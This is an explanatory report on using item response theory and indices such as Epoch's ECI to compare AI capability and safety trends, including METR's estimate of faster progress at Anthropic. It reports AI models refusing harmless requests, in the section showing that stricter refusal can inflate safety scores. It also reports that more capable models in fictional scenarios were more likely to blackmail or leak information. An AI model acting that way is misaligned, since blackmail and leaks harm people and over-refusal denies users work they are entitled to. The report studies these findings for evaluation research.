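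Combining benchmarks into an index does not obviously help. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. By August 2026, critics were arguing that the equality between these rises comes from the statistical model rather than from the AI systems, and that there is no good y-axis for plotting AI capability.

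The comparison also depends on the link function, the curve that converts the distance between a model's trait and an item's difficulty into a chance of passing. Analysts use the logistic curve by convention. If an analyst instead fits the capability scores in the five-generation example with the normal curve, which has a similar S shape, the four steps that were equal under the logistic curve become 0.62, 0.56, 0.49 and 0.43, and progress appears to slow by about 30%. With a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly, the steps become 0.9, 1.7, 4.1 and 11.0, and progress appears to accelerate. All three curves fit the scores perfectly because every item in the example has the same difficulty. If the analyst uses the same curve for safety, capability growth between generations 4 and 5 is 1.4 times safety growth under the normal curve, twice under the logistic curve and 23 times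 under the Cauchy curve.

The critics also object that people design benchmarks to suit current models. Lizka suggests that when existing tests cannot tell similar models apart, people are under pressure to create ones that can, so a collection of benchmarks may contain too many tasks around the levels where models cluster. New tests may then separate models more sharply than old ones. Von Hippel and Hamrock explain that if items on a later test discriminate twice as well, a statistical model that assumes constant discrimination will show the spread of ability doubling, even if the actual spread has not changed. An index can avoid that error by estimating each benchmark's discrimination, but it must then assume that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. If the shape can vary between benchmarks, a slowdown in model progress can look the same as a change in the tests.

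Natural units do not entirely remove the difficulty. Lizka is more comfortable with measures such as time horizons, which give the length of task, in human working time, that a model can usually complete. Minutes are an interval scale for time, but not necessarily for capability. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, any model that doubled the record would have added as much capability as all previous AI research combined, which few people would accept about a routine new release.

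Some scales are still more believable than others. Nielsen (2015) warns against "radical agnosticism" using the example of three students who score 1000, 1500 and 1510 on the SAT, a US college admissions test. The second student is very probably closer in ability to the third than to the first, even if nobody knows the exact ratio between the two gaps. Large differences between AI models deserve the same trust. Switching from one ordinary curve to another may change how large a single release's advance appears, but leave the overall rise over several years much the same.

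The choice of curve is also partly testable. When items vary in difficulty and their curves share a shape, responses from enough models can rule out some shapes. Analysts can refit an index with several curves, or with only benchmarks that predate the models being scored, and report whether an apparent acceleration remains. Nielsen's method also gives the smallest distortion that would reverse the result.

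This is a good defence of cautious statements about capability trends. It gives much less support to comparisons with safety, because even when the intervals on each scale are well established, the analyst is still free to choose how many units of one scale equal a unit of the other.

### Possible substitutes for a common unit

Ranks can be compared without a common unit. If a model is second of 20 in capability and fifteenth in safety, it is less safe than most of the others, and rescaling the scores doesn't change that. But the average rank of 20 models is always 10.5 on both lists, so ranks cannot show that safety as a whole is falling behind capability.

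Comparing ranks can also hide a real change in a gap. In an example by Bond and Lang, children's reading skill has four levels, from 0 to 3. Two Black children start at levels 0 and 2, and two white children start at levels 1 and 2. A year later, every child has moved up one level, so the gap in ranks is unchanged. But if the step from level 1 to level 2 is trivial, the gap in skill has fallen from 1.15 standard deviations to zero. If that is the only step that matters, the gap has risen from zero to 1.15 standard deviations.

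Capability and safety trends can be compared in time, a unit they share. Lizka recommends using benchmark data to measure lags, such as how far one type of model trails another, which doesn't require trusting the size of a point. To measure the lag between capability and safety, someone must first decide which safety level should go with each capability level. Suppose a regulator wants safety to reach 50% by the time capability reaches 73%, and 73% by the time capability reaches 88%. In the five-generation example, capability reaches 73% in generation 2 and safety reaches 50% in generation 3, a lag of one generation. Capability reaches 88% in generation 3 and safety reaches 73% in generation 5, so the lag grows to two generations. Rescaling the tests would change the scores assigned to these levels but not when the models reached them.

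A lag measures delay, though, and a longer delay need not mean a larger shortfall. Von Hippel and Hamrock make this point about gaps expressed in years of learning. Children's progress usually slows with age, so the same difference in skill takes longer to make up in later grades, and the gap seems to grow when measured in years.

Anchoring replaces test points with outcomes that people care about. Nielsen's 2023 paper did this by using each child's answers to predict adult outcomes. The eighth-grade gap between Black and white children then corresponded to a difference of 15–20% in income and wages at age 25, or 14 percentage points in the chance of completing college. If researchers could express both capability and safety in money, they could measure the gap between them.

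But the result depends on the anchor. In the same paper, the spread of achievement grew by about 50% between the earliest and latest grades when Nielsen anchored it to schooling, and by as much as 400% with anchors based on earnings. Bond and Lang add that a scale tied to wages differs from one tied to the logarithm of wages, and that choosing between them is a judgement about welfare. The logarithm treats a rise from $20,000 to $40,000 as equal to one from $100,000 to $200,000.

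A further difficulty for AI is that harm depends on capability as well as on safe behaviour. If a new model fails half as often as its predecessor but each failure does three times the damage, the expected harm per use rises by 50%, even though its safety score has improved. Expected harm may be the figure a regulator needs, but it does not measure safety separately from capability. The most serious harms are also rare or have never happened, so there would be little data to anchor them.

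Setting a required safety level for each capability level avoids the need for a common unit. The lag example then becomes a rule that a model scoring 88% on the capability test must score at least 73% on the safety test. Rescaling the tests doesn't change whether a model meets the requirement, as long as the requirement is rescaled too, but it can change the margin. The rule is more useful for deciding whether to release a model than for judging which trend is faster. However, experts must justify the required levels on other grounds, and a saturated safety test cannot check a requirement stricter than its hardest items.

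The remaining option is to score each model twice on each task, once for completing it and once for completing it safely. Both results are then counted in tasks, so they can be compared without converting units. Suppose an older model completes 60 of 100 tasks, 54 of them safely, and a newer one completes 90, 78 of them safely. Completions rose by 30 and safe completions by 24, so unsafe completions doubled from 6 to 12, and their share of all completions rose from 10% to 13%.

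These figures describe behaviour on that set of tasks, and a different mix could change them. They also don't measure whether a model refuses tasks it should refuse, unless the test-makers include such tasks and count refusal as the safe result. This method also saturates once the newest models complete every task safely.

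## How does item response theory place model generations on one capability scale?

Few benchmarks stay useful long enough to compare many generations of models. MMLU separated GPT-3 from GPT-4 but no longer separates the best models, and both GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on FrontierMath Tier 4. To follow capability from GPT-3 to the present, analysts have to combine many tests into one scale. Item response theory can do this. It also gives a margin of error for each model's position, and that margin grows quickly when scores are near a ceiling.

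### Estimating models and items together

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each AI model and a column for each item, with a 1 for every pass and a 0 for every failure. The two-parameter model uses the logistic formula to calculate the probability of each result from the AI model's capability, θ, and the item's discrimination, a, and difficulty, b. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole table given those values. A computer then searches for the values of θ, a and b that maximize the likelihood.

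One simple way to search is to alternate between estimating the models and estimating the items. The analyst uses the raw scores to get provisional values of θ, then estimates a and b for each item. An item that only the strongest models pass gets a high b, and an item that weak models pass almost as often as strong ones gets a low a. The analyst then holds the item values fixed, re-estimates θ for each model, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing.

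When two models are tested on the same items, each item a model passes counts toward its capability estimate in proportion to the item's discrimination, regardless of the item's difficulty. Difficulty matters when the models are tested on different items, because a model that scores 60% on a hard test then ranks above one that scores 60% on an easy test.

The table can't determine the scale's zero or its unit, because the probabilities depend only on a(θ − b). Adding 100 to every θ and b doesn't change the probabilities, and neither does doubling every θ and b while halving every a. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fixes the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1, which puts GPT-5 at about 2.65. A different choice would change that number, but not the order of the models or the ratio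 between two growth rates. A claim that progress has doubled in speed therefore doesn't depend on this choice, though it does depend on the logistic curve.

### Precision and the perfect score

An item tells the analyst most about models near its own difficulty. Its information at a given trait level is

I = a²P(1 − P)

The information of a whole test is the sum over its items, and the standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of that sum. For a test of 100 items with a = 1 and b = 0, the results are:

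| Model's θ | Expected score | Information | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 10.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.8 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.25 | 2.0 |

To locate a model at θ = 4 as precisely as one at θ = 0, the test would need more than 1,400 such items. A hundred items with b = 4 would give the same precision, which is why adaptive tests choose items near the test-taker's level.

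A more discriminating item gives more information only about models whose ability is near the item's difficulty. Doubling an item's discrimination a from 1 to 2 quadruples its information at that difficulty, but cuts it to about a thirteenth four units above, where the response curve has flattened. A benchmark of sharply discriminating items with very similar difficulties can therefore distinguish between models in one generation extremely well and between those in the next hardly at all.

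A model at θ = 6 would pass all 100 items in the table's test about 78% of the time. The likelihood of a perfect record is the product of 100 values of P, each of which rises with θ. A perfect record is therefore more likely at θ = 20 than at θ = 10, and the likelihood has no peak. The responses show only that the model is probably above some level.

Analysts can get a finite estimate by adding a prior, a distribution that describes which trait levels are plausible before anyone sees the responses. If the prior is a bell curve centred on 0, the most probable θ for a perfect score on this test is 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1 and 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2, although the responses are the same. Generations that all scored 100% would get the same estimate under the same prior, so capability would seem to have stopped growing.

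### Linking an old benchmark to a new one

Linking requires shared items or shared test-takers. AI analysts mostly use shared test-takers, meaning models that took both an old benchmark and a new one. Their scores on the old benchmark give their θ, and their scores on the new one then show how hard it is.

Suppose each benchmark has 100 equally difficult items, and the old benchmark has slope a = 1 and difficulty b = 0. Two models take both benchmarks. They score 73% and 88% on the old one, which places them at θ = 1 and θ = 2, and 27% and 50% on the new one. The second model has an even chance of passing each new item, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 2, and the difference between the two models' new scores implies a slope of 1. A later model that takes only the new benchmark and scores 73% is therefore at θ = 3.

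The method breaks down if the shared models are too strong for the old benchmark:

| Shared models' scores on the old benchmark | Their scores on the new benchmark | Estimated difficulty of the new benchmark | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% and 88% | 27% and 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 98% and 99% | 50% and 73% | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 97% and 99% | 50% and 73% | 3.5 | 0.9 |

If two models score 98% and 99% on the old benchmark, one more wrong answer there lowers the estimated slope from 1.4 to 0.9. If they score 73% and 88%, one question changes the slope by only about 5%. If both scored 98%, the old benchmark would give them the same estimated capability, and no finite slope could explain why their scores differ on the new one.

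An error in the slope changes the apparent speed of progress. If a later model raises the best score on the new benchmark from 73% to 88%, the gain is 0.7 units of θ with the steeper slope and 1.1 with the flatter one, so a single unresolved question about an old test can make later progress look 60% faster.

The same problem arises when the shared models score near 0% on the new benchmark, since its estimated difficulty then depends on a few lucky passes. Adding more shared models averages out this luck, but not errors that affect them all. If two of the old benchmark's 100 questions have wrong answer keys, even a perfect model will usually score 98%, so adding more perfect models would still give the same wrong position on the scale.

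### 38 benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied this approach to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It used each benchmark's overall score because results on individual items are often unavailable. Its formula replaces θ with a model's capability and gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope. The difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50%.

The data contained 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To keep the links between models and benchmarks strong, the researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme parameter values that works much like a prior.

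Among models that set a new record when they were released, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fit uses no information about release dates, so it doesn't assume a steady rise. The result also doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. Repeating the fit 100 times with benchmarks dropped at random gave a median of 0.54 units a year.

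The paper acknowledges that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models had done well on them, so most of the scores lay on the flat lower part of the curve. Such scores show that a benchmark is far above the models' capability, but not how far. Later models provide the higher scores needed to estimate this, and the whole scale then has to be refitted. The scale is therefore least settled in its newest part, where people most want to know whether progress is speeding up.

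Using overall scores also has drawbacks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would get twice the weight, because the fit would count each half as a full benchmark. The fit also assumes that scores can reach 100%, so faulty questions make a benchmark look harder, or its slope flatter, than the valid questions alone would imply.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI used this method to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive. The current version is Bayesian, so it combines priors with the data to produce a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. A model's ECI is the average of its capability range. Epoch AI reports it with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical assumptions hold.

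The ECI scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI rose at a rate of 14 points per year after September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to between 0.7 and 0.85 units on the older scale, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so 0.55 units per year would be 13 to 16 ECI points. The two estimates agree, although they share much of their data.

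Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. This rule excludes models with nearly perfect scores on every test, because such results give little more than a lower limit on capability. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0 or 100%.

The statistical distribution that Epoch uses can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes a score of 100% to 99.9%. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% taken alone would correspond to an ECI of about 178. If Epoch had chosen 99.99% instead, the same perfect score would correspond to about 189. A model's results on other benchmarks usually constrain its estimate, but only if some of those benchmarks are still hard enough.

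Slopes also determine how soon a benchmark stops being useful. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The two have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Rise in ECI needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

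ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty better than WeirdML does, but WeirdML stays informative for longer. At the frontier's pace of 14 ECI points a year, models would cross the middle of ARC-AGI's range in about 11 months and the middle of WeirdML's in two and a half years. At ECI 170, the formula gives expected scores of 99.4% on ARC-AGI and 88% on WeirdML. One more ECI point would then add about 0.1 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 0.9 on WeirdML.

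Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof", which is true in that the scale has no maximum and a saturated benchmark can still help to place older models. But the index can place new models precisely only while people keep producing harder benchmarks and testing enough models on both old and new ones.

### How much one score reveals

A toy calculation with the index's formula shows that capability estimates become much less precise as scores approach 100%. Suppose scores on the private questions of FrontierMath Tier 4 vary around their expected values by the same number of percentage points at every level. A score of 50% then places a model at an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% places it at 176 ± 4. At 14 points a year, those margins equal about three weeks and three and a half months of progress. Under the same assumptions, the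 98% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra gives an ECI of about 181 ± 10.

Assuming constant scatter probably overstates the loss of precision, because scores usually vary less near 100%. Epoch's model allows for this by making the scatter proportional to √(P(1 − P)). With that rule, the margin is about 1.7 points at 95% and about 2.7 at 98%. So precision falls by a factor of two to five between a score of 50% and one of 95%, depending on how much the scatter shrinks.

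A symmetrical margin is also misleading near a ceiling, because the model could be much further above the estimate than below it. With constant scatter, one standard deviation around a score of 95% runs from about 91% to 99%, which correspond to ECI scores of 173 and 183. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the interval for Gemini 3 Pro has this shape, running from 151.5 to 158.4 around an estimate of 154.0. Some intervals, including the one for the early reasoning model o1-mini, extend further below the estimate instead, so ceilings are not the only cause of the asymmetry.

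### Is one number enough?

If a single trait determines performance, a model's ECI should predict its score on every benchmark, apart from random noise. Researchers can test this by examining the residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted scores. If all of one developer's models do better than predicted on the same kind of task, they have a strength that ECI doesn't capture.

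*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether it can recognize where a picture was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified. The paper treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on images. It also cites an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is close to general capability. He called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

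Still, one number accounted for 81% of the variation, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Much of this predictive power comes from comparing models that are years apart, since newer models tend to be better at almost everything. When two current models from different developers are only a few ECI points apart, a difference in specialization can easily outweigh the difference in general capability.

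Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is as good at mathematics as expected for a model with a general index of 160. Because Epoch scales the separate indices to match the general one, readers can use them to identify a model's relative strengths, but not to tell whether models as a group are better at mathematics than at software.

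Most people do very well on the puzzles in ARC-AGI but score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models have shown the opposite pattern. With one trait and positive slopes, the person or AI model with the higher θ must have the higher expected score on every test, so no parameter values can reproduce both patterns on a single scale.

An extension of the index in August 2026 therefore gave each test-taker four abilities:

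P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Here c is the score expected from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question. Each benchmark has four weights, a₁ to a₄, which set how much each ability counts. A model scores above the midpoint when the weighted total of its abilities exceeds the benchmark's threshold, d. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests).

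The four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than a single ability. But the researchers had results for only 6% of the possible pairings, or about six scores for a typical test-taker, and many combinations of abilities and weights fitted them equally well. To get a stable answer, they had to assume that human experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the one before. Even then, four of their ten runs reached a second solution, which placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic scale.

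The assumption about new releases is reasonable for ranking models, but it partly builds in the trend that a comparison of generations should measure. Its effect is strongest on the "legacy QA" scale. Nobody had run the eight benchmarks that define this ability most clearly on any model released after mid-2024. By then, most models already scored around 90% on them. The positions of newer models on that scale therefore came from the assumption, and the researchers left the scale out of their forecasts. If developers stop running a benchmark once it saturates, it can no longer show whether later models are better or worse at what it tests.

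### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used such an index to measure whether progress at Anthropic had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is accelerating the company's own research. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. Their main public measurement relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, but too few results connect the internal and public data for its scores to be comparable with Epoch's.

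Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. When METR varied its methods, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

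The ratio compares lower and higher parts of the scale, so points must mean the same in both. It also requires good estimates of the newer benchmarks' slopes. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. If the models that connect the old and new tests already scored close to 100% on the old ones, an error in the slopes could make progress seem faster or slower than it was. Using hundreds of benchmarks would average out much of the random error, but not an error that affects most of them in the same direction.

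The estimated acceleration depends on the earlier growth rate as much as the recent one. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier growth was understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. For the first to explain the whole difference, Anthropic's earlier growth would have to have been about 36% faster than the index suggests. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that overfitting, in which models improve more on the benchmarks than on similar work elsewhere, could have inflated the estimate.

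*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested an earlier method of detecting accelerations on simulated data. The method usually detected a real doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. That false-positive rate applies to the paper's procedure, not to METR's, but it shows how easily noise can look like an acceleration. On real data, the paper's procedure found that progress across the industry became 1.95 times as fast around April 2024. METR's baseline starts at about that time, so its estimate would describe a second acceleration, in addition to the one that came with reasoning models.

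A single jump can also look like faster growth. Suppose capability normally rises by one unit a year, but one breakthrough adds an extra 0.9. That year's gain is 1.9 units, the same as if progress had become 1.9 times as fast. The next year's gain would be 1 unit after a single jump and 1.9 units after a lasting speedup. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the question of whether Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to represent half a year's progress in two months, reflected a single jump or a lasting speedup.

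Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone were compatible with a single jump at Mythos. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper line, and that including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Later models are the right evidence for this question, but saturation is likely to be worst for them, and outsiders can't check how precisely the internal benchmarks place them on the capability scale.

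METR also relied on evidence that it considered more informative than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of it. The public evidence makes some acceleration likely, but its estimated size depends heavily on the choice of models and methods. The estimate covers only capability. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

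## What does item response theory show about safety benchmarks?

Two research groups applied item response theory to safety benchmarks in 2026, counting a safe response as a correct answer. One group found wide differences among models that all score above 95%. The other found that safety benchmarks measure at least two traits, and that a developer can raise a model's average score on these benchmarks by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

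### Models that score above 95%

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model separately to six benchmarks. In four, including AIR-Bench 2024, HarmBench and Anthropic Red Team, models respond to harmful or risky prompts and an automatic judge marks each response as safe or unsafe. The other two are multiple-choice tests. One is the biology part of WMDP, where a correct answer counts as unsafe because the questions cover knowledge that could help someone make a bioweapon.

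Anthropic Red Team is saturated, with 67 of the 77 models scoring above 95%, but the estimated θ of those 67 models ranges from 1.19 to 6.06. On HarmBench, 19 models score above 95%, and none do on AIR-Bench or the two multiple-choice tests. A chart of safety progress could therefore be nearly flat or have plenty of room to rise, depending on which of these benchmarks it used.

Plain scores already separate a model at 95.7% from one at 99.9%. On 1,000 items, those scores correspond to 43 failures and one failure, a difference more than six times its standard error. Spagliardi and colleagues regard the wide range of θ as extra resolution because two such models can differ by nearly five units, but converting the scores to θ stretches the difference without making it more certain. The two measures also put the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every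 benchmark.

The prior partly determines how much the conversion stretches the difference. Suppose all 1,000 items have a = 1 and the same difficulty, chosen so that 43 failures give a θ of about 1.2.

| Prior for θ | θ with 43 failures | θ with one failure | Standard error with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 5.02 | 1.00 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 2 | 1.21 | 4.29 | 0.66 |
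| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 1.19 | 3.51 | 0.43 |

Spagliardi and colleagues used the prior in the bottom row. This prior pulls the best model towards the average, so it cannot have created the wide range they found. But it also more than halves the standard error for the same responses, so much of the apparent precision at the top comes from assuming that extreme values of θ are rare. Their paper gives the formula for the standard error but no values for the top models.

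Neighbouring models near the top remain hard to tell apart. In the example, a second failure lowers θ by less than the standard error, with or without a prior. One mistake by the automatic judge could have the same effect.

Item response theory can distinguish between models with the same score. Only 50 different scores above 95% are possible on 1,000 items, so some of the 67 models must tie. The two-parameter model weights items by their discrimination, so it can rank tied models by which items they failed. The accuracy of that ranking depends on how well the analyst knows the discriminations.

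### Item estimates from a small number of models

Discrimination is hard to estimate from a few dozen models, or even a few hundred. Suppose every tested model above some level of θ passes an item and every model below it fails. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical step, and the estimate of the discrimination parameter *a* grows without limit. This can easily happen by chance with 20 models but hardly ever with 2,000.

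*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measured this instability by randomly splitting 192 models into two halves and fitting each half separately. The researchers took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how sharply the same items discriminated in the other. On average, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. With priors that limited extreme estimates, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

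Spagliardi and colleagues also used a prior for discrimination, so their estimates are probably closer to the better figures. Even then, about a quarter to a third of the estimated discrimination of the items that appear most discriminating would be due to chance. The 192 models are also not independent of one another, since 36 come from one developer, Alibaba.

This matters less for a model's overall position, which depends on hundreds of items, than for choosing a few "best" items, as the adaptive tests in both papers do. It matters most near the ceiling, where a model's θ may depend on the weights of two or three failed items.

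### How many traits do safety benchmarks measure?

The same paper examined whether one trait could explain the results of eight benchmarks. AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark contain harmful requests and mainly reward refusal. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and rewards answering them. Health-ORSC tests how models handle health questions that could be risky in some contexts, and TruthfulQA tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. For the 134 models with complete results, the researchers estimated a separate θ on each benchmark.

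They then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of unobserved factors that could account for the correlations between tests. A test's loading on a factor describes how closely the test follows that factor. If there is only one factor, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.94, 0.94 and −0.77 would produce a correlation of 0.88 between the first two tests and −0.72 between each of them and the third. The correlations between HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard are close to these. The first two correlate at 0.89, and their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse harmless ones more often too.

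One factor explained 47% of the variance in the eight sets of estimates, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm.

The evidence against a single safety trait is strong, but the evidence for exactly three is weaker. Some of the usual statistical criteria favoured three factors and others two, and the researchers firmly conclude only that there are at least two. The factor names are also only rough descriptions. For example, Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests, but it grouped with TruthfulQA rather than the other refusal tests.

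### Raising a safety score by refusing more

An average across benchmarks can rise when a model becomes stricter without becoming better at recognizing harm. Suppose a model scores each request by how harmful it seems and refuses everything above a threshold. Harmless requests average −1 and harmful ones +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 0, the model refuses 84% of harmful requests and answers 84% of harmless ones. If the developer lowers the threshold to −1, the model refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only half of the harmless ones.

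With five harmful-request benchmarks and one harmless-request benchmark, as in the paper, the average score would rise from 84% to 90% after the change. A model that refused everything would average 83%. If the harmless requests instead counted as much as all the harmful ones together, the average would fall from 84% to 74%. The direction of the safety trend therefore depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the collection includes.

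If the model got better at telling the two kinds of request apart, so that they averaged −1.5 and +1.5, both scores would rise to 93% with the threshold at 0. Plotting the two scores separately shows whether a model has improved in this way or only become stricter. Safety tests still mostly measure refusal of harmful requests, although *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes a move towards counting helpfulness as well, for instance by giving credit when a model explains why it cannot fulfil a request.

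Tests of a model's judgement can have the same weakness. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and decide whether each is unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a proportion π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the constant answer scores 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that five of 21 real models scored lower, even though all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of record, gives the constant answer only 0.5.

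### Do safety scores just follow capability?

A safety score can also rise because models have become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting such gains as progress in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU, and standardized each benchmark. As each model's capability score, they used the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models. It captured 71% of the variance in the standardized scores. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer behaviour.

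| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
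| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so TruthfulQA followed general capability about as closely as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, and they recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

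A benchmark's correlation with capability can depend as much on its scoring formula as on its topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. One measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while another, the root mean square calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score also includes a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, so a more capable model can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated.

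A chart that used TruthfulQA to represent safety would probably show safety keeping pace with capability even if developers did no separate safety work. A chart that used WMDP would show safety falling as models learned more biology. A high correlation with capability does not prove that a test is invalid, though, because capable models may really be more truthful.

Later tests confirm some of these results. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between capability and scores on the part of BBQ, a social bias test, where the text contains enough information to answer the question. Desai and colleagues later found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is also often the only bias result in announcements of commercial models.

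*PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. This suggests that safety and capability are independent, but only if those votes measure capability. Ren and colleagues had classified the same leaderboard, then called LMSYS Chatbot Arena, as a safety benchmark for alignment with human preferences.

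Wang, Han and colleagues compared agent-safety benchmarks with MMLU and GPQA on about 20 models. R-Judge scores correlated with MMLU at 0.76 when measured by F1 and 0.71 by balanced accuracy, but at only 0.16 when measured by the share of safe records that models correctly identified as safe. In a separate set of fictional scenarios, more capable models were somewhat more likely to blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour.

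Their results also show that such correlations are unreliable with few models. On seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between correctly recognizing safe records and scoring well on AgentHarm, which measures how little of a harmful task an agent completes. The correlation was −0.64 on those seven models but 0.02 on 18 models. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation with an absolute value of at least 0.5.

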